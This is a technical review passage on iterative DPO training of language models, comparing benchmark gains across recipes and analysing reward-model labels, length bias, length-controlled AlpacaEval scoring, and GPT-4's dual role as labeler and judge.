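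The table compares these results with those from the other re-runs. Each project's academic average covers different tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Iterative DPO run | Labels | GSM8K, start to final | Academic average, start to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Mistral | PairRM | 41.9 to 32.3 | 65.7 to 64.5 |
| Snorkel's model, tested by Wu and colleagues | PairRM | 41.9 to 36.8 | 65.7 to 66.3 |
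| Zhang and colleagues, Zephyr | PairRM | 47.2 to 43.2 | 57.0 to 58.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3 | PairRM | 76.7 to 80.1 | 61.3 to 64.8 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama-3 | RLHFlow's pairwise model | 73.5 to 72.9 | 50.0 to 52.0 |
| *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Llama-3 | RLHFlow's pairwise model | 73.4 to 81.3 | 55.5 to 58.8 |

Only the run by Wu and colleagues showed a general decline, and their DPO baseline was also weak in other respects. Losses in mathematics were more common. Mathematics scores fell in all three Mistral-based runs with PairRM but rose in the Llama-3 run with PairRM. PairRM alone can't be the cause, so the starting model or the training settings must matter too.

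The last two rows are harder to explain because the runs used the same SFT model, prompts and preference model. In Xie and colleagues' run, the GSM8K score rose to 77.8 after one round and fell to 72.1 after the second. The run with eight answers per prompt ended 8.4 points higher. Choosing the best and worst of eight answers may give more reliable labels on math problems than comparing two random ones, but the teams may also have used different training settings.

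SPPO's academic results depend on which tests are included. Its average rose in the evaluation by Wu and colleagues, but fell from 61.1 to 60.1 when Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on a different set of six tests. The fall came mostly from a 9.4-point drop on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding that Wu and colleagues hadn't used.

### Mathematics with checkable answers

Math problems with known answers don't need a reward model, because a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. This avoids the reward model's length bias and its errors on technical questions, but a correct answer reached by bad reasoning still counts as correct.

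DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards popular. On February 16, 2025, Zhang, Yao and colleagues on the RLHFlow team applied iterative DPO to math to see whether simpler methods would also work. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, and took prompts from the MATH training set and Numina-Math. As in the chat recipe, they paired the highest- and lowest-scored answers, but they scored the answers with a set of rules.

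The model card for RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1* gives scores on five math benchmarks but not the number of rounds. It also covers two other methods, PPO and RAFT. RAFT fine-tunes the model only on its best answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 30.2 |
| RAFT | 20.0 | 77.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
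| Iterative DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 51.8 |
| Base model after SFT | 20.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 44.4 |
| SFT, then iterative DPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 |

Iterative DPO raised the base model's average by 16.8 points. PPO's average was 4.8 points higher still, but the gap shrinks to 1.9 points without AIME, which has only 30 problems and where PPO's lead amounts to five of them. With SFT first, iterative DPO matched PPO's average. The card lists this as a gain of 21.6 points over the base model, but 14.2 of those came from SFT and 7.4 from DPO. PPO was run without SFT first, so the tie doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

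A second RLHFlow study, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, April 2025), was less favorable. It compared several methods on the same base model, using MATH 500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, and averaged scores over 16 answers per problem. It left out AIME because the results were too noisy.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% |
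| RAFT | 52.3% |
| PPO | 52.5% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% |
| GRPO | 56.3% |

GRPO is the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1. It samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

With four answers, one correct (reward 1) and three wrong (reward −1), the correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Iterative DPO would train on only the correct answer and one of the wrong ones.

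Xiong, Yao and colleagues found that GRPO's main advantage over the simplest form of reinforcement learning came from ignoring problems where every sampled answer was wrong. Iterative DPO should share that advantage, because it needs a correct answer to pair with a wrong one and so can't train on those problems. Its lower score therefore probably has another cause.

One possible explanation is how often the model generates new answers. In the April study, GRPO and RAFT sampled answers to 1,024 problems at a time and trained on them before sampling again. RLHFlow's chat recipe used 20,000 prompts per round, so the model was updated about 310 times before it generated new answers. RAFT++ adds a correction for answers sampled from a slightly older version of the model and limits the size of that correction. It scored 3.8 points higher than RAFT, but using the correction without the limit gave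 worse results than plain RAFT.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues may also have put less work into the iterative DPO baseline. They say they tuned every method, but they ran DPO with the February code. DPO's average on these three benchmarks barely changed, from 48.5% to 48.8%, while RAFT's rose from 48.9% to 52.3%.

### Where the method stood in 2025 and 2026

According to Xiong, Yao and colleagues, GRPO had become the default by April 2025 in many open projects that tried to reproduce or extend DeepSeek-R1, often without a stated reason. In February 2025, RLHFlow publicly released math models trained with several rounds of DPO, though the team labels them unofficial.

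Ai2's Olmo 3, released in late 2025, uses DPO only once, between SFT and a final reinforcement learning stage that uses rewards a program can check where possible. The DPO pairs for its reasoning models aren't on-policy, because a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answers. Reinforcement learning then supplies the fresh samples that iterative DPO was meant to provide.

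Research on the multi-round approach continues and now focuses largely on exploration. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show that iterative methods that seek a Nash equilibrium can have the same weakness that Xie and colleagues proved for DPO. Relying on chance to find good answers can become exponentially less efficient as the KL penalty gets weaker. They propose adding deliberate exploration and provide a practical version for fine-tuning language models.

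## Which ingredient produced the gains: the reward model, the prompts or the rounds?

Snorkel, RLHFlow and Storm-7B differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 scores from 2024.

| | Snorkel | RLHFlow | Storm-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-8B after RLHFlow's own SFT | OpenChat-3.5-0106 |
| Reward model | PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) | Bradley-Terry model (8 billion) | Starling-RM-34B (34 billion) |
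| Prompts | UltraFeedback, about 20,000 per round | Six public collections, 20,000 per round | Nectar, number not stated |
| Samples per prompt | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Pair selection | Best against worst | Best against worst | Better against worse |
| Reference model | Previous round's model | SFT model | Previous round's model |
| Length measure | None | None (penalty in the reward for the concise model) | Penalty in the loss after round one |
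| On-policy rounds | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Headline score | 30.2% (raw) | 37.2% (LC), later corrected to 31.3% | 50.5% (LC) |
| LC win rate, start to finish | 17.1% to 26.4% | 10.2% to 37.2% (31.3% after the correction) | 17.7% to 50.5% |

The three models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the reward model. The final LC win rate rises with the reward model's size, but Storm-7B, which scored highest, also had the fewest samples per prompt and the fewest on-policy rounds, and it would be odd to conclude that those choices raised its score.

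### Why the headline scores can't be ranked

Snorkel AI reported a raw win rate because AlpacaEval had no length control in January 2024. The other two headline scores are length-controlled.

The starting models also differ in quality. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it had an LC win rate of 51.1% before further training, slightly above Storm-7B's final score. A mediocre recipe applied to that model would look better than any of the three recipes in the table.

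Comparing gains instead of final scores helps only a little. RLHFlow started from a model with no preference training, so even offline DPO on a public dataset added 12.3 points. Snorkel started from a model that Mistral AI had already tuned for chat, which may have left less room for improvement.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

Comparisons within each project have a similar problem, because the data source, the labeler and the amount of training usually changed together. RLHFlow's offline baseline differed from its iterative run in all three, and Storm-7B's second round introduced the model's own answers, a new labeler and the length penalty at the same time. Snorkel published no offline baseline.

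Separating the ingredients takes a different experiment for each one.

| Ingredient | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The labels | Prompts, sampled answers, training settings |
| Prompts | The prompt set | Number of pairs, source of answers, labeler, training settings |
| On-policy data | The model that writes the answers | Prompts, labeler, number of pairs, training settings |
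| Rounds | How often the updated model writes new answers | Prompts, labeler, total number of updates |

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* represents the rounds with one adjustable number, $s$, the number of training steps before the model that writes the answers gets the latest weights. At $s = 1$, the current model writes every answer, and a very large $s$ amounts to offline training.

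*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets with the same training settings for each model, which prevents extra tuning from favoring one dataset. But those settings may suit one dataset better than another. Tuning every run equally hard is the alternative, but it takes far more compute.

### One round against three

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) used nearly the same recipe as Snorkel, but with one round instead of three. It sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from Snorkel's starting model, ranked them with PairRM, and paired the best with the worst.

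They used these pairs to compare DPO with several other losses, including their own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO needs no reference model. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, so length alone doesn't change the score, and it trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a margin of $\gamma$. CPO, another loss in the comparison, also drops the reference model but doesn't divide by length.

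The table compares three of these one-round models with Snorkel's model and Wu and colleagues' DPO re-run. All five started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used PairRM's labels.

| Model | Rounds | LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | Raw win rate | Length in characters | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (Meng and colleagues) | 1 | 26.8% | 24.9% | 1,808 | 16.3 |
| CPO (Meng and colleagues) | 1 | 23.8% | 28.8% | 3,245 | 22.6 |
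| SimPO (Meng and colleagues) | 1 | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,193 | 21.0 |
| DPO (Snorkel) | 3 | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 | 20.7 |
| DPO (Wu and colleagues) | 3 | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 | – |

One round of DPO matched Snorkel's three rounds on the LC win rate. Snorkel's model did better on the raw win rate and on Arena-Hard, neither of which corrects for length, and its answers were 51% longer. CPO's results suggest that length explains much of Snorkel's lead. CPO produced the longest answers in the table and the highest Arena-Hard score from a single round of data, although its LC win rate was lower than DPO's.

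The extra rounds may also have made Snorkel's model worse at mathematics. Its GSM8K score was 5.2 points below the starting model's, while one round of DPO barely changed the score (40.5 to 40.3).

This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rounds, because Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate and $\beta$, and Snorkel's settings are unknown. Tuning clearly matters here, since Meng and colleagues' single round also beat all three rounds of Wu and colleagues' re-run. With PairRM as the labeler, though, there is no sign that a second and third round improved the answers rather than just lengthening them.

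### Better labels for the same kind of data

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the RLHFlow team, in their experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The results for one round of DPO were:

| Labels | LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | Raw win rate | Length in characters | Arena-Hard v0.1 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.0% | 25.3% | 1,920 | 22.3 | 68.7 |
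| PairRM | 40.3% | 37.9% | 1,883 | 32.6 | 49.8 |
| ArmoRM | 48.2% | 47.5% | 2,000 | 35.2 | 54.5 |

The new labels added 7.9 points to DPO's LC win rate. All nine training losses in the comparison improved, by 1.0 to 11.2 points, so the benefit doesn't depend on DPO. Meng and colleagues describe the reward model as the main change, not the only one. They also changed SimPO's settings, so the DPO figures are safer to use.

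On AlpacaEval, one round with a stronger reward model did better than three with a weaker one. The single round with ArmoRM reached 48.2%, while the tuned baseline in the SELM project reached 33.2% after three rounds of DPO on the same Llama model with PairRM's labels. But Meng and colleagues reached 40.3% after one round with PairRM, so at least seven of those 15 points come from something other than the reward model. One likely factor is that SELM generated only one new answer per prompt and compared it with two old ones. The SELM baseline also gained on GSM8K, while the ArmoRM run lost 14.2 points. A firm answer would require testing both reward models with both numbers of rounds under the same settings, which none of these experiments does.

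In RLHFlow's own test with UltraRM-13B, labels also mattered a great deal, but the effect seems to level off among good labelers. For *Tulu 3* (2024), a family of open models, Ai2 had five language models label the same 10,000 prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, then trained a model on each set of labels. Average scores on a broad set of tests ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. All five labelers were strong general-purpose models, so the test doesn't show how much a far weaker one would lower the scores.

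### Removing length bias without a new reward model

A reward model can also give better labels if one corrects a known fault in it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, do this for length bias without any retraining. They assume that each reward is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they plot reward against length for all the scored answers and fit a smooth curve, $\hat r(|y|)$, that follows the local average. The corrected gap between two answers is

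$$\hat\Delta = \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(|y_1|) - \hat r(|y_2|)\big]$$

For example, suppose answers of 2,000 characters average a reward of 1.6 and answers of 1,000 characters average 1.0. If a long answer has a reward of 2.0 and a short one has 1.7, the long answer scores 0.3 higher. Subtracting the 0.6 difference between the averages gives −0.3, so the short answer ranks higher after the correction. Correcting 300,000 scores this way takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

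Huang and colleagues tested the method on answers that Meng and colleagues had already sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, five for each of about 60,000 prompts. They changed only the labels and ran one round of DPO. One of their two reward models was RLHFlow's Bradley-Terry model, published as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. For comparison, they tried the flat penalty of 0.001 points per character from RLHFlow's concise model. The table gives LC win rates, with average answer lengths in characters in parentheses.

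| Chat model and reward model | Before DPO | Original rewards | Flat penalty | Calibrated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0% (1,521) | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0% (1,521) | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

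Calibration added 6.7 to 9.6 points over the original rewards, about as much as the switch from PairRM to ArmoRM. This comparison is the cleanest evidence in this section because the prompts, the answers and the DPO settings stayed the same. The flat penalty per character produced most of the gain on Llama. On Gemma, it made the answers shorter than before training, probably because a fixed penalty is too high for some combinations of reward model and answer length.

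A reward model's bias can look negligible in its scores and still have a large effect on the trained model. In the RLHFlow team's own test, its reward model's scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 with answer length. Yet one round of training Llama on pairs of the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest made Llama's answers 22% longer.

The results also suggest that a larger reward model is not necessarily better. With the original rewards from these two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama reached about 41%, roughly what Meng and colleagues got with the much smaller PairRM. The larger models gave better results than PairRM only after the correction for length.

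The method assumes that longer answers are no better on average, which may be wrong for technical questions that need detail. Huang and colleagues also didn't test the trained models on Arena-Hard. Calibration didn't prevent all the damage from DPO. Llama's average on eight other benchmarks fell from 62.7 to 60.5 with FsfairX's original rewards and to 61.9 with the calibrated ones.

A length term in the loss had a much smaller effect in a single round. Meng and colleagues also tested the length-regularized loss used for Storm-7B. In all three of their runs that started from chat models, its LC win rate stayed within one point of plain DPO's. Plain DPO had hardly lengthened the answers in those runs, so the length term had little to correct. Unlike calibration, the loss also can't change which answer counts as the winner.

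### Does it matter who writes the answers?

For *Tulu 3*, Ai2 compared datasets that used the same prompts and GPT-4o labels but different sources of answers. In one, other models wrote both answers in each pair, while in another, the SFT model always wrote one of them. Including the SFT model's answers raised the average score without repeated rounds. This is a weaker form of on-policy training than in the iterative recipes, where the current model writes both answers.

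Only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs in Ai2's final mixture for the 8B model are in the set Ai2 labels on-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes mixing a one-off batch like this with existing data as a cheaper alternative to querying a judge throughout training.

The benefit of on-policy data depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat off-policy DPO by 5.7 points of LC win rate in math and 7.0 in coding, but lost by 2.9 in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. Answer length didn't explain the pattern. A plausible reason is that answers from stronger or more varied models can add ideas to open-ended writing, while a model learning math benefits more from seeing its own mistakes.

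*3D-Properties* (2024) found the same advantage in math. On the MATH dataset, DPO worked best when the model being trained had written both answers in each pair, and replacing either answer with one from another source made the results worse.

Training on on-policy data can also pass on the reward model's faults. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), every method did better with on-policy data, but the models became more verbose because the reward model used to select the pairs favored long answers. An AlpacaEval gain from on-policy training therefore depends partly on the task and partly on the reward model.

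### New prompts count for something

Ai2's experiments suggest that part of the improvement in Snorkel's and RLHFlow's later rounds came from the new prompts in each round. Scores on several tests rose as the number of different prompts increased. When Ai2 instead increased the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 using the same 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the average score stayed about the same and the scores on GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly.

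Prompts the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, and the best mixture contained both. All of these experiments used a single round and answers from several models, so they show the direction of the effect but not how large it would be in a recipe like RLHFlow's.

### Refreshing the answers

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) provides the most direct test of the rounds. On a summarization task, it compares five rounds of DPO with five passes over the first round's data. In both cases, the starting model generated the first batch of answers and a reward model supplied the labels. The model that kept generating new answers continued to improve, while the one trained on the fixed batch got worse after its first pass.

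That result supports the original argument for iteration, that a fixed dataset becomes outdated as the model changes. But the task is to write short summaries, which vary much less in length and format than answers in open-ended chat.

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced Storm-7B, reports a similar comparison. The offline model, trained with extra passes over Nectar's pairs, had an LC win rate of 29.6%, while iterative DPO without a length penalty reached 45.5%. But the offline model scored highest on Arena-Hard, at 22.1, compared with 20.7 for Storm-7B and 18.1 for the iterative model without the penalty. The iterative runs also switched the labeler from GPT-4 to Starling-RM-34B.

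Part of the benefit of iterating may come from having a separate reward model. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared offline DPO with three-round DPO on two small Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They gave both methods the same initial preference data and trained the reward model on the same pairs, from the same SFT checkpoint. Iterative DPO still did better than offline DPO.

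A separate reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from. The proposed explanation for its benefit is that it learns those preferences more accurately than a model trained with DPO. The DPO model also judges answers implicitly, because its log-ratios assign a reward to each one. When both judged newly generated answers, the separate reward model was right more often. This fits the conjecture by Dong and colleagues that judging answers generalizes better than writing them.

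Zhang, Zhou and Cai then tried to get the same benefit without generating new answers. Their method, DP3O, trains on the original pairs but replaces the all-or-nothing labels with ones that account for the reward model's confidence. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a 70% chance of being better, the training target lies between 70% and 100%. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

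If this holds for larger models, better labels explain much of the gain that seems to come from fresh answers. However, the controlled experiments used small models and preferences simulated by a single "golden" reward model, and the researchers expect on-policy answers to account for some of the gap. No one has separately measured how much the second and third rounds contributed in the 2024 chat recipes.

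### Training settings can hide all of this

Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates after users complained that the released model had become worse at other tasks.

| Learning rate | LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8% | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6% | 77.0 | 62.3 |
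| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Changing one setting moved the LC win rate by 14.9 points, more than ArmoRM's labels or the length calibration did. The highest score came with a 21.1-point drop on GSM8K.

Ai2 found a similar sensitivity to training settings on its broader set of tests. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the average score for length-normalized DPO ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of passes over the data. The choice among five judges had changed the average by only 0.7 points.

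This matters for the rounds because each one adds updates. A model that continues from its latest weights for three rounds can end up further from its starting point than a model trained once, as it would with a higher learning rate. If an experiment compares one round with three at the same learning rate, a gain that seems to come from fresh answers could therefore come from the extra training. This risk varies by model. On Gemma-2-9B-it, three learning rates gave LC win rates between 71.0% and 72.4%, with almost no change in GSM8K.

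## How much of the AlpacaEval gain remained after length control?

About 60% of Snorkel's gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 remained after correcting for answer length, compared with about 87% of Storm-7B's. The same calculation isn't possible for RLHFlow because its developers reported a raw win rate only for the final model. Even a length-controlled gain may be inflated, because the correction doesn't account for formatting and GPT-4 influenced both the training labels and the benchmark's judgments.

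### How the adjustment came about

AlpacaEval's developers already knew that the judge favored long answers. According to Dubois and colleagues, they had left this uncorrected because people showed a similar bias in the data they analyzed. The leaderboard made it a bigger problem, since models could exploit an automatic judge in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

Snorkel AI announced its second place in January 2024 without mentioning length. But according to its April post, the team noticed that PairRM and the judge both favored long answers, and it asked for the length adjustment in a GitHub issue.

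The request that Snorkel describes is almost certainly issue 225 in AlpacaEval's repository, which Dubois and colleagues cite as "Length-balanced AlpacaEval 2.0" and credit to Viet Hoang Tran Duong. Duong is very probably Snorkel's Hoang Tran, because the names overlap and the issue matches the request, but neither Snorkel nor Dubois and colleagues make the connection.

Duong proposed the length-balanced win rate, which averages results for longer and shorter answers separately. In reply, Balázs Galambosi suggested dividing by a function of length. AlpacaEval's developers chose their regression over both, and Galambosi became a co-author of the paper that introduced the regression.

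### The rescored gains

Length control reduced the gain from 15.5 points to 9.3 by raising the starting model's score and lowering the trained model's. The starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, writes shorter answers than the GPT-4 Preview baseline (1,676 characters on average against 2,049), so its score rose from 14.7% to 17.1%. Snorkel's trained model writes longer answers than the baseline, and its score fell from 30.2% to 26.4%.

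The table gives the same calculation for other runs, with gains computed before rounding. The scores come from *S-SPPO*, *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* and Dubois and colleagues.

| Model | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Raw gain | LC gain | Share kept | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | 14.7% to 30.2% | 17.1% to 26.4% | 15.5 | 9.3 | 60% | 1,676 to 2,736 |
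| Snorkel with best-of-16 | 14.7% to 34.9% | 17.1% to 30.0% | 20.1 | 12.9 | 64% | 1,676 to 2,616 |
| Wu and colleagues' DPO re-run | 14.7% to 23.4% | 17.1% to 22.3% | 8.7 | 5.2 | 60% | 1,676 to 2,189 |
| Storm-7B | 12.4% to 50.3% | 17.7% to 50.5% | 37.9 | 32.8 | 87% | 1,376 to 2,045 |
| Storm-7B's recipe without the length penalty | 12.4% to 57.6% | 17.7% to 45.5% | 45.2 | 27.8 | 62% | 1,376 to about 5,600 |

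These shares are rough. If Snorkel's LC gain were two points higher or lower, which is within the benchmark's margin of error, its share would be 73% or 47%. The shares also depend slightly on the scale used. In log-odds, which the regression uses, Snorkel's share is still 60%, but Storm-7B's is 79%.

*S-SPPO*'s own Mistral model reached an LC win rate of 30.84%, up 80% from the starting model's 17.11%. The paper describes the LC win rate as doubling from 14.72%, but that figure is the starting model's raw win rate, so the comparison overstates the gain.

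For RLHFlow's main model, Dong and colleagues report a raw win rate of 45.4% and an LC win rate of 37.2%, both under the original judge settings. Length control lowered the final score by 8.2 points, more than twice the 3.8-point drop for Snorkel's model. In the earlier three-round run by Xiong and colleagues, it lowered the score by 6.3 points. Xiong and colleagues later reached an LC win rate of 34.79% with a stronger reward model and a better prompt set, but didn't test the two changes separately.

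Having PairRM choose among 16 answers didn't make Snorkel's length problem worse. The chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the model's single answers, and 3.6 of the 4.6 points that this step added remained after length control. One possible reason is that PairRM processes only the first 412 tokens of an answer, so it can't reward length beyond that point.

### How the share changed from round to round

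Scores for each round are available for Storm-7B and for the three methods that Wu and colleagues ran on Snorkel's starting model. The table shows how much of the total raw gain up to each round remained after length control.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 117% | 73% | 60% |
| IPO | 110% | 46% | 38% |
| SPPO | 87% | 76% | 70% |
| Storm-7B | 65% | 83% | 87% |

The share of the gain that remains can exceed 100% because the regression fits a separate length coefficient for each model. In the first three rows, the share falls as answers get longer. IPO's answers grew the most, from 1,693 characters after round one to 2,760 after round three, and it kept the smallest share of its gain. Later rounds of these runs therefore added length faster than anything else the judge valued.

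Storm-7B shows the opposite trend because its answers grew early. They lengthened by half in round one, to 2,058 characters, almost exactly the baseline's length, and then stayed close to it. Rounds two and three added 19.8 points to the raw win rate and 21.1 to the LC win rate. Length control reduced the total gain, but all of that reduction comes from the first, offline round, where length control raised the starting model's score because its answers were short.

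The share of the gain that remains after length control barely changes with a different judge setup. *S-SPPO* reports scores for SPPO's final Mistral model under two GPT-4 judges. The second gives a length-controlled win rate 6.4 points higher, but the share that remains is 67% instead of 70%. For SPPO's Llama-3 model, the shares are 90% and 92%. That model's answers grew from 1,899 characters, already near the baseline's length, to 2,066, so there was little to correct.

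### Which models lost their places

Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the leaderboard as it stood on March 19, 2024. The largest drops in rank were among preference-trained open models, while proprietary models, which often write shorter answers, tended to rise.

| Model | Length in characters | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
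| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Snorkel with best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |

Length control moved Snorkel's best-of-16 entry from second place to tenth. Three weeks later it was twelfth, so the scoring change accounts for most of its fall, as Snorkel said. The entry had been 19 points ahead of GPT-4's June 2023 version on raw scores, but the two were level after length control.

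According to Dubois and colleagues, the pattern fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. This needn't have been deliberate, because a reward model that favors length is enough to produce the pattern. The three models with the largest losses among the top fifteen all have PairRM, a reward model, in their names. Rank changes exaggerate small differences where many models have similar win rates. Near the bottom of the table, Guanaco-13B lost 12 places when its win rate dropped by half a percentage point.

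### What the correction leaves in

The regression removes only the effect of length, so anything else that sways the judge, such as bold text or numbered lists, still counts as quality. Dubois and colleagues point out that further terms could correct for other biases, but AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate doesn't include any.

Arena-Hard's later style control does account for formatting, so it gives some idea of how much formatting matters. *AlphaDPO* (2024) reports raw, length-controlled and style-controlled Arena-Hard scores before and after offline DPO. The table gives the gains in points.

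| Starting model | LC gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Raw gain on Arena-Hard | LC gain on Arena-Hard | Style-controlled gain on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first setup | 16.2 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second setup | 27.9 | 11.5 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.7 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 11.9 |

Style control reduced the second Llama setup's length-controlled Arena-Hard gain from 9.3 to 4.0 points, but did not reduce the first setup's. The second model scores 11.7 points higher than the first on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, but 5.8 points lower on style-controlled Arena-Hard. The benchmarks use different prompts, which could explain part of this reversal, but not the drop from 9.3 to 4.0, because both figures come from the same answers.

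None of the three iterative recipes came with a style-controlled score. Controlling for style could change RLHFlow's score a lot, because its final model used many more lists and bold headings than its offline model.

Developers can also game a length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's score between 23% and 29% using only length instructions.

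### GPT-4 as labeler and judge

Controlling for length also doesn't show whether a model has learned the judge's preferences. In all three recipes, GPT-4's preferences reached the chat model through the training labels, and a version of GPT-4 then evaluated the model.

| | Snorkel | RLHFlow | Storm-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels behind the reward model | UltraFeedback, one of six datasets | UltraFeedback, Capybara and Orca, among ten datasets | Nectar |
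| GPT-4 labels used directly for DPO | None | None in the iterative run | Nectar's rankings, in round one |
| GPT-4 answers in the team's own training data | None | In SFT datasets such as GPT4-LLM | Probably, among Nectar's top answers |
| AlpacaEval judge | GPT-4 Preview | GPT-4 Preview | GPT-4 Preview |

Storm-7B's training was the most closely tied to GPT-4, whose rankings supplied the labels for the first round and trained the reward model for the other two. Storm-7B also kept the largest share of its gain after length control. It may have learned GPT-4's preferences other than length while a penalty held its length down, or its answers may have improved. The AlpacaEval scores aren't enough to tell which.

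This influence is easy to overlook when the reward model is small. SPPO and S-SPPO both used PairRM, which had learned partly from GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback. Wu and colleagues describe SPPO's results as achieved without external supervision from GPT-4, and in 2026 *S-SPPO* made a similar statement about its own training. Those statements are correct in the sense that GPT-4 labeled none of the new pairs.

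There is some evidence that judges favor familiar answers. When Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Preview with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Claude's win rate rose from 40.4% to 43.3%, while the scores of three other models fell. GPT-4's June 2023 version fell the most, from 30.2% to 20.5%. Mistral Large's win rate rose from 32.7% to 45.5% when it judged itself. Because the ranking didn't change, self-preference is probably smaller than the differences between these models. But they all came from large companies, so the test provides little evidence about a 7B model trained on the judge's preferences.

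*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) notes that the AlpacaEval developers' warning about models trained on GPT-4's outputs also applies to length-controlled win rates.

Labels from a GPT-4 model don't guarantee a high LC win rate, however. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares GPT-4o's labels with a simple rule based on the size of the model that wrote each answer. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a surprisingly low AlpacaEval score and answers about 200 characters longer. The paper attributes the low score to GPT-4o preferring longer answers and the length correction then penalizing the model for writing them. This is plausible but untested. If it is right, length control corrects for at least one preference that a GPT-4 labeler and a GPT-4 judge share.

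### AdapAlpaca, a rival correction

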